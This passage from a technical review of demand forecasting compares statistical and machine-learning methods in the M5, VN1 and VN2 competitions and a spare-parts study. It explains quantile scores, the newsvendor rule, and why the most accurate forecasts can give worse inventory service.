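| Greek retailer | RMSSE | SBA, 1.069 | Boosted trees, 1.026 | 4% |
| M5, single products in single stores | WRMSSE | Average of two smoothing methods, 0.905 | Neural networks, 0.875 | 3% |
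| M5, all levels | WRMSSE | ES_bu, 0.671 | Boosted trees, 0.520 | 22% |
| VN1 | Absolute error plus bias | Naive, 50.7% | Hybrid, 46.4% | 8% |
| M4 monthly sample, without the 2018 entries | OWA | Average of three classical methods, 0.867 | Pretrained TiRex, 0.855 | 1% |
| Economic series, 2025–26 | MASE | ARIMA, 0.540 | Pretrained TiRex, 0.556 | −3% |

In both the M5 and the Greek test, machine learning had a 3% to 4% advantage in forecasting daily sales of single products, scored by squared errors. The two tests used different retailers, years and inputs, so their agreement supports a small advantage in these data. However, the advantage was not significant on intermittent products in the Greek test. The large gap of 22% comes from summed sales, where the best entries better estimated the overall level and weekly pattern.

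The M3 re-test is weak evidence about retail today because it covers short monthly series without zeros, and its networks were trained on one series at a time. The M5 is much better evidence, but it compares the best of thousands of entries with a handful of benchmarks that the organisers ran with standard software. Statistical methods might have done better with more effort. One sign of this is that a team using state-space models came first at level 12 in the M5's contest on forecast distributions.

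Accuracy also varies more within each of the two families than between them. In the M5, the organisers' random forests and neural networks had errors roughly twice the winner's. At the Greek retailer, the gap between trees and networks was larger than the gap between trees and SBA, and Hobor and colleagues found an even larger gap between trees and networks.

*Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a review of the competitions, reports a definite trend towards better machine learning forecasts. It also notes that nobody has systematically tested the influence of explanatory variables, which is the hardest confounding factor to remove. Most of the statistical methods above used past sales alone, while the M5 winners also used prices and events. Ma and Fildes came closest to a fair comparison. Their regressions and boosted trees both used prices and events, but only the trees also used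 past sales.

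## Forecast distributions, stock and service

Most of the contests so far scored a forecast of a single number per day, but a shop deciding how many units to keep on the shelf needs a high quantile of demand, such as the level that demand exceeds on only one day in ten. The M5 organisers scored quantiles in a second competition, and a later contest, VN2, scored the cost of the stock. On one spare-parts contract, some of the most accurate forecasts led to poor service.

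### Why a shop needs more than the average

Suppose a shop restocks the example product every night. The product sells 0, 1, 2 or 5 units a day, 0.9 on average. Each missed sale costs $1, and each unit left on the shelf overnight costs $0.20.

| Units in stock each morning | Missed sales per day | Units left over per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | $0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $0.62 |
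| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | $0.58 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | $0.66 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.1 | $0.82 |

The cheapest choice is 2 units, more than twice average sales. Another unit is worth stocking as long as it saves more in missed sales than it costs to hold. This gives a general rule, which operations researchers call the newsvendor rule. The shop should stock the quantile at this level:

level = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of a leftover unit)

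Here the level is 1 / 1.2 = 0.833. Sales are at or below 1 unit on 80% of days and at or below 2 units on 90%, so the shop needs to stock 2 units to reach that level. If a missed sale cost $10, the level would be 0.98 and the shop would need 5 units.

Products with the same average sales can need very different stock levels. Kolassa compares two products that both sell 0.4 units a day on average and nothing on most days. The best forecast for both is 0.4 under squared error and zero under absolute error. But sales of the first follow a Poisson distribution, and sales of the second follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation. The first sells more than three units on 0.08% of days and the second on 2.6%. A shop that starts every day with three units of each would run short of the first about once in three and a half years and of the second about nine times a year.

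### The quantile score

The usual score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss, which Browell (2020), in *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition*, writes out for a contest on wind power. For a quantile at level u, a forecast q and actual sales y, it is:

loss = u × (y − q) if sales reach or exceed the forecast

loss = (1 − u) × (q − y) if sales fall below it

At level 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the best forecast is the median. At level 0.975, a unit of shortfall adds 39 times as much to the loss as a unit of excess, so the best forecast is higher. The next table gives the expected loss for the example product, including the loss from submitting the mean as the forecast of every quantile.

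| Forecast | Level 0.5 | Level 0.75 | Level 0.835 | Level 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.45** | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 (the mean) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.55 | **0.53** | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 | **0.48** | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 0.68 | **0.10** |

The mean is not the best forecast at any of these levels. The shop's daily cost in the first table is 1.2 times the loss at level 0.833, so a contest that scored only this quantile would rank forecasters by the cost of stocking what they forecast, at least for a shop that restocks every night.

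### The M5 uncertainty competition

The M5 organisers ran a contest on forecast distributions alongside the accuracy competition, using the same Walmart data. Entrants had to forecast nine quantiles for every series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). These were the median and the ends of four intervals: 0.25 and 0.75 for the interval that should contain 50% of outcomes, 0.165 and 0.835 for 67%, 0.025 and 0.975 for 95%, and 0.005 and 0.995 for 99%. For 42,840 series and 28 days, that makes about 10.8 million numbers.

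Entrants forecast all twelve aggregation levels directly, because quantiles do not add up as means do. The 0.975 quantile of the example product is 5 units. If two shops sell it independently, the 0.975 quantile of their combined sales is 7 units instead of 10, because both shops rarely sell unusually many units on the same day.

The organisers averaged the pinball loss of each series over the 28 days and the nine quantiles, and divided it by the average absolute day-to-day change in past sales since the product's first sale. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) points out that this scale is zero for a product that has sold the same amount every day since its first sale. The organisers then weighted the series by dollar sales and the levels equally, as in the accuracy competition. The result is the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL).

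For the example product, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would score 0.164 in the long run, and one who submits zero for all nine quantiles would score 0.336. The zero forecast, which beat the mean under MASE, does badly here because four of the nine correct quantiles are above zero.

The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page lists the prizewinners as David Lander and Russ Wolfinger of the United States, Nikolay Mamonov of the Russian company GoodsForecast, and Ioannis Nasios of the Greek company Nodalpoint. The first two entries scored 0.154 and 0.159. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes the third entry as a mixture of those two kinds of model, built to predict sales one day at a time.

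The state-space entry that came sixth overall but first at level 12 scored 0.162. Its four authors, led by Rafael de Rezende, describe it in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*. They give its gains over the organisers' benchmarks at each level:

| Level | WSPL of this entry | Gain over seasonal naive | Gain over exponential smoothing | Gain over ARIMA |
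|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (company) | 0.081 | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| 3 (store) | 0.119 | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| 5 (department) | 0.121 | 46% | 31% | 28% |
| 9 (store and department) | 0.175 | 33% | 15% | 13% |
| 10 (product) | 0.304 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| 11 (product and state) | 0.274 | 21% | 7% | 8% |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.264 | 27% | 12% | 13% |

These gains imply that exponential smoothing and ARIMA, the strongest benchmarks, both scored about 0.205 overall. The contest winner's error was about 25% lower, close to the 22% in the accuracy competition. The gains again came mostly from summed sales. But at level 12, the best entry beat exponential smoothing by 12%, compared with about 4% in the accuracy competition. One likely reason is that standard software for exponential smoothing and ARIMA assumes bell-shaped errors, which are a poor fit for a product with mostly zero sales even when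 the average is right.

De Rezende's team simulated 28 days of sales 10,000 times for each product in each store and took the quantiles of the simulated values. They drew each day's sales from a negative binomial distribution, then updated the product's average by exponential smoothing, as if those sales had happened, before drawing the next day's. They adjusted the average with multipliers for the weekday, the month, the day of the month and special events, which they estimated for each department in each store. The model did not use prices.

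They added up a product's simulated sales across stores as if the stores were independent. This makes the forecast range too narrow if the product's sales rise in all stores at once, which may be why the gains were so small at level 10. To support their choice of distribution, they cite *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) by Ziel, another entrant, which found the negative binomial the best single distribution for level 12 among several candidates, including the Poisson.

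A store that waits a week for deliveries needs the distribution of total sales over that week, which the contest did not score. Adding up daily quantiles does not give it. For the example product, the 0.975 quantile is 5 units for one day and 15 units for a week, not 7 × 5 = 35. Simulated futures give the weekly distribution directly, because each simulated week has a total.

Joannes Vermorel of Lokad, the software company where the team worked at the time, points out in the lecture *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition* that single products in single stores counted for little in the score, as they did in the accuracy competition. He also argues that supply chain costs come from the extremes, when unexpectedly high demand empties shelves or unexpectedly low demand leaves stock unsold.

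### Wide and narrow forecasts

The choice of score can also change the ranking when forecasts are whole distributions. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) studies "proper" scores, meaning those for which the true distribution always has the best expected score. Real forecasts never match the true distribution exactly, and proper scores differ in which errors they penalize more.

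The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters get the mean right but the spread wrong.

| Forecast standard deviation | Logarithmic loss | CRPS | Pinball loss at level 0.975 |
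|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.42 | 0.56 | 0.058 |
| 2 (too wide) | 1.74 | 0.66 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 2.23 | 0.61 | 0.111 |

The wide forecast scores better under the logarithmic loss, while the narrow one scores better under the CRPS. Buchweitz and his co-authors prove that the narrow forecast scores better under the CRPS for any shape of distribution. They also re-ranked the top entries of the M5 uncertainty competition with both scores, and the entries with wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic loss as under the CRPS.

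The M5's score averages the pinball loss over nine quantile levels, so it is close in form to the CRPS. In the table, the narrow forecast has the lower average loss, but a store that relied on it to meet demand 97.5% of the time would meet it only 84% of the time. The wide forecast has the lower loss at the 97.5% level. A retailer that knows which quantile it stocks should therefore score that quantile separately.

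### Checking the whole distribution

Kolassa advises forecasters to predict and assess whole distributions. One of his checks tests whether actual sales are consistent with the forecast distribution. For the example product, the forecaster replaces each day without sales with a random number between 0 and 0.6, each day with one sale with a random number between 0.6 and 0.8, and so on for higher sales. If the forecasts are correct, the resulting numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because sales are whole numbers, the results would pile up at a few values without the random draw.

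He applied the check to daily sales of 1,000 series from each of two European retailers, up to 100 days ahead. A Poisson regression on weekday, price, trend and Christmas clearly failed, because real sales vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. A negative binomial regression with the same inputs did better, but no better than a much simpler forecast that used, for example, the sales on all past Fridays as the distribution for next Friday. All the methods gave too little probability to high sales, which determine how much stock a shop needs.

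Passing this check is not enough, because a forecaster can pass without predicting when a promotion happens. The earlier product sells 40 units a day during a one-week promotion and 10 on the other 21 days. A forecaster who gives every day a 25% chance of 40 and a 75% chance of 10 would pass. The pinball loss would score this forecaster worse than one who correctly predicted the timing. Kolassa recommends such scores as an alternative to the check, and says a company should also assess the consequences of its forecasts, such as the cost of replenishment errors.

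### Does better accuracy lead to better stock decisions?

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) tested this on the M5 data in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*. They produced quantile forecasts with popular methods and simulated an order-up-to policy, in which a store regularly reviews its stock and orders enough to reach a target. They calculated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales for various policy settings and demand patterns.

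Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially for intermittent products and when reviews were frequent and lead times (the wait between order and delivery) were short.

If a leftover unit of the example product costs $0.02 instead of $0.20, the best stock is 5 units, at a cost of 8 cents a day. Stocking 6 units costs 10 cents and stocking 4 costs 16 cents, so one unit too many adds 2 cents a day, while one too few adds 8 cents. Error measures that treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike cannot show this difference. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues argue in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that setting safety stock, the extra units a firm holds in case demand is high, requires good estimates of the upper part of the sales distribution.

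### 38 methods on a spare-parts contract

Chin and colleagues studied a harder case, a logistics operator that supplies spare parts under a contract. Customers order several parts at once, and an order counts as filled only if every part is available. If each part is in stock 90% of the time, independently of the others, an order for five parts can be filled only 59% of the time. About 70% of the operator's monthly values are zero, and new stock takes about six months to arrive.

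They ran 38 methods, from moving averages to neural networks and pretrained forecasters. Each method forecast the total demand for 3,828 parts over a six-month lead time. Every method then went through the same stock rule:

target stock = forecast per month × 7 + z × σ × √7

The 7 is the six-month lead time plus the month between reviews, and σ is the method's estimate of how much monthly demand varies. The safety factor, z, is 0.84 for a service target of 80%. With these targets, Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders and counted how many the operator could have filled completely.

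| Method | Accuracy rank (of 38) | MASE | Orders filled | Stock held, relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small (pretrained) | 3 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 8 | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 34 | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
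| Hybrid | 36 | 3.52 | 90% | 1.47 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Croston's method came 35th on accuracy but filled 86% of orders, while TimesFM came 8th and filled 54%. Across all 38 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and filled orders was -0.555 (95% confidence interval -0.78 to -0.26). The correlation stayed negative for every service target from 70% to 95%. Many of the methods are near-duplicates, such as the three moving averages. With one method from each of the eight classes, the correlation was -0.88, though that is based on only eight points.

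The accuracy ranking uses the unusual MASE described earlier, which leaves a method's error undivided for any part where a three-month average was exactly right. Suppose a part had no demand in the last three months of training data and none in the next six. The average is then exactly right, and a method that forecast 3 units scores 3 for that part, as if its error were three times the average's. This heavily penalizes over-forecasting on inactive parts. Chin and colleagues report that changing the scale hardly affected the rankings (correlations of at least 0.99), but a different scale does not necessarily remove this effect.

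### Over-forecasting as hidden safety stock

Their explanation is that a forecast that is too high adds excess stock. Suppose demand for a part averages 0.5 units a month and σ is 1. The rule gives a target of 3.5 + 2.2 = 5.7 units. A method that forecasts 0.8 units a month raises the target by about two units, to 7.8, and the operator is more likely to have the part when an order arrives.

The direction of the errors fits this account. On a sample of 500 parts, Croston's method forecast 8.9 units too many per part over twelve months and ADIDA 8.5 too many, while TimesFM forecast 8.3 too few. More than half of the absolute error of Croston's method came from months without demand, compared with about a quarter for the naive method. Croston's method is more likely to over-forecast because its forecast stays the same after a part stops selling than because of its theoretical bias, which is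 at most about 10% and probably too small to explain the excess.

The over-forecasting methods held more stock, as expected if extra stock explains their better service. Six methods filled more than 80% of orders for at least 80% of the equipment fleets the contract covers, a target that Chin and colleagues chose as an illustration. Those six held 1.2 to 1.5 times as much stock as the naive method.

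However, the amount of stock does not fully explain the share of orders each method filled. SBA filled 85% of orders with 1.36 times the naive method's stock, while Moirai filled 72% with 1.38 times. TimesFM filled almost as many orders as the weighted moving average with well under half the stock. The table does not compare Croston's method and TimesFM at the same level of stock, a comparison that would be useful to an operator that pays for its stock.

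In one of two further tests of the mechanism, Chin and colleagues multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by constants from 0.5 to 2. Across that range, the share of months with demand that the stock fully covered rose from 52% to 72%, and the value of the stock rose from 0.3 to 3.1 times its level under the original forecasts. The forecasts were most accurate with a constant of 0.75, but the stock then covered 59% of those months, against 64% with the original forecasts. So even within a single method, the most accurate forecast and the one that gives the best service differ.

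In the other test, they gave each method its own safety factor instead of the common one. With the factor that minimised each method's cost, the correlation weakened from -0.555 to -0.278 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). With the factor that maximised each method's service, it was -0.384 (p = 0.02). Much of the reversal came from applying one safety factor to methods with different biases. With only 38 methods, though, a correlation of -0.278 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong negative one.

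Raising the safety factor also did not give every method a high fill rate. At the largest factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average still filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while the over-forecasting methods reached 97% to 98%. The factor multiplies the method's estimate of variation, so it probably adds little stock for parts where a method forecasts almost no demand and almost no variation.

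The reversal did not hold on every dataset. The public data contain no multi-part orders, so Chin and colleagues measured service for each part separately, as the share of months with demand that the stock fully covered. By this measure the correlation was:

| Data | Correlation between accuracy and service |
|---|---|
| The operator's spare parts | -0.58 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts | -0.17 |
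| M5 products, by month | +0.36 |

On the M5 sample, the more accurate methods gave better service. Only about 5% of its monthly values in the last year were zero, so over-forecasting in months without demand had little chance to count against a method. Sparse demand alone does not explain the reversal, which was weak on the Royal Air Force parts even though 90% of their monthly values are zero. On those parts, under-forecasting by the pretrained models and over-forecasting by Croston's method and its variants roughly balanced.

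Chin and colleagues also changed how the pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 prepares its input. The model normally subtracts a series' mean, which is close to zero for a part that rarely sells. When they subtracted the mean of the months with demand instead, the model's bias almost vanished, and the share of real orders filled rose from 54% to 63%. Its error also rose, from 0.831 to 0.948, so the original version would have ranked higher in an accuracy contest. They also tried 31 ways of training the model further on the operator's data, and none was more accurate than the original.

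### A contest scored on stock cost

The VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, which followed VN1, asked for orders instead of forecasts. Entrants managed simulated stock for 599 combinations of store and grocery product. They ordered stock at the end of each of six weeks, and the goods arrived after a two-week lead time. Each lost sale cost 1 euro, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.20 euros. These are the costs in this section's first example, so the newsvendor level is again 0.833.

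The winner describes his method in a report, Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*. He had three years of weekly sales, 43% of them zero, and a record of when each product was out of stock, which was the case in about 11% of weeks. He treated those weeks as missing, so that the model would not mistake an empty shelf for a lack of demand. He then trained boosted trees on all the series together, with a separate model for each of the next three weeks. The forecasts for the first two weeks predicted how much stock would remain when the order arrived, and the third set the target:

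target stock = forecast + 0.967 × φ × √forecast

The number 0.967 is the 0.833 quantile of the standard normal distribution, and φ sets how much stock to add for uncertainty. With φ = 1 and a forecast of 4 units, the target is 5.9. Szabłowski trained the trees on squared errors, chose their settings by the mean absolute error and chose φ by the total cost on past data.

His total cost was 3,763 euros, 13.2% below the 4,334 euros of the organisers' benchmark, which ordered enough to cover four weeks of demand as forecast by a seasonally adjusted moving average. His entry and the benchmark used different forecasts and different ordering rules, so the result does not show how much of the saving came from better forecasts. It also comes from a single eight-week simulation, which has the same weakness as the M5's single test period.

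The winning rule was not ideal for slow sellers because Szabłowski rounded the forecasts to whole units. A product with an expected demand of 0.4 units a week therefore had a forecast and a target stock of 0. If its sales follow a Poisson distribution, stocking none costs 0.40 euros a week and stocking one unit costs 0.20. He suggests replacing the formula with quantiles from a forecast distribution, which would avoid the problem.

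Organisers who score forecasts by cost have to choose the costs instead of an error measure, and Szabłowski notes that companies rarely observe these costs directly. If a missed sale of the example product costs 1 euro, the best stock is 5 units when a leftover unit costs 0.02 euros, 2 units when it costs 0.20 euros and none when it costs 1 euro.
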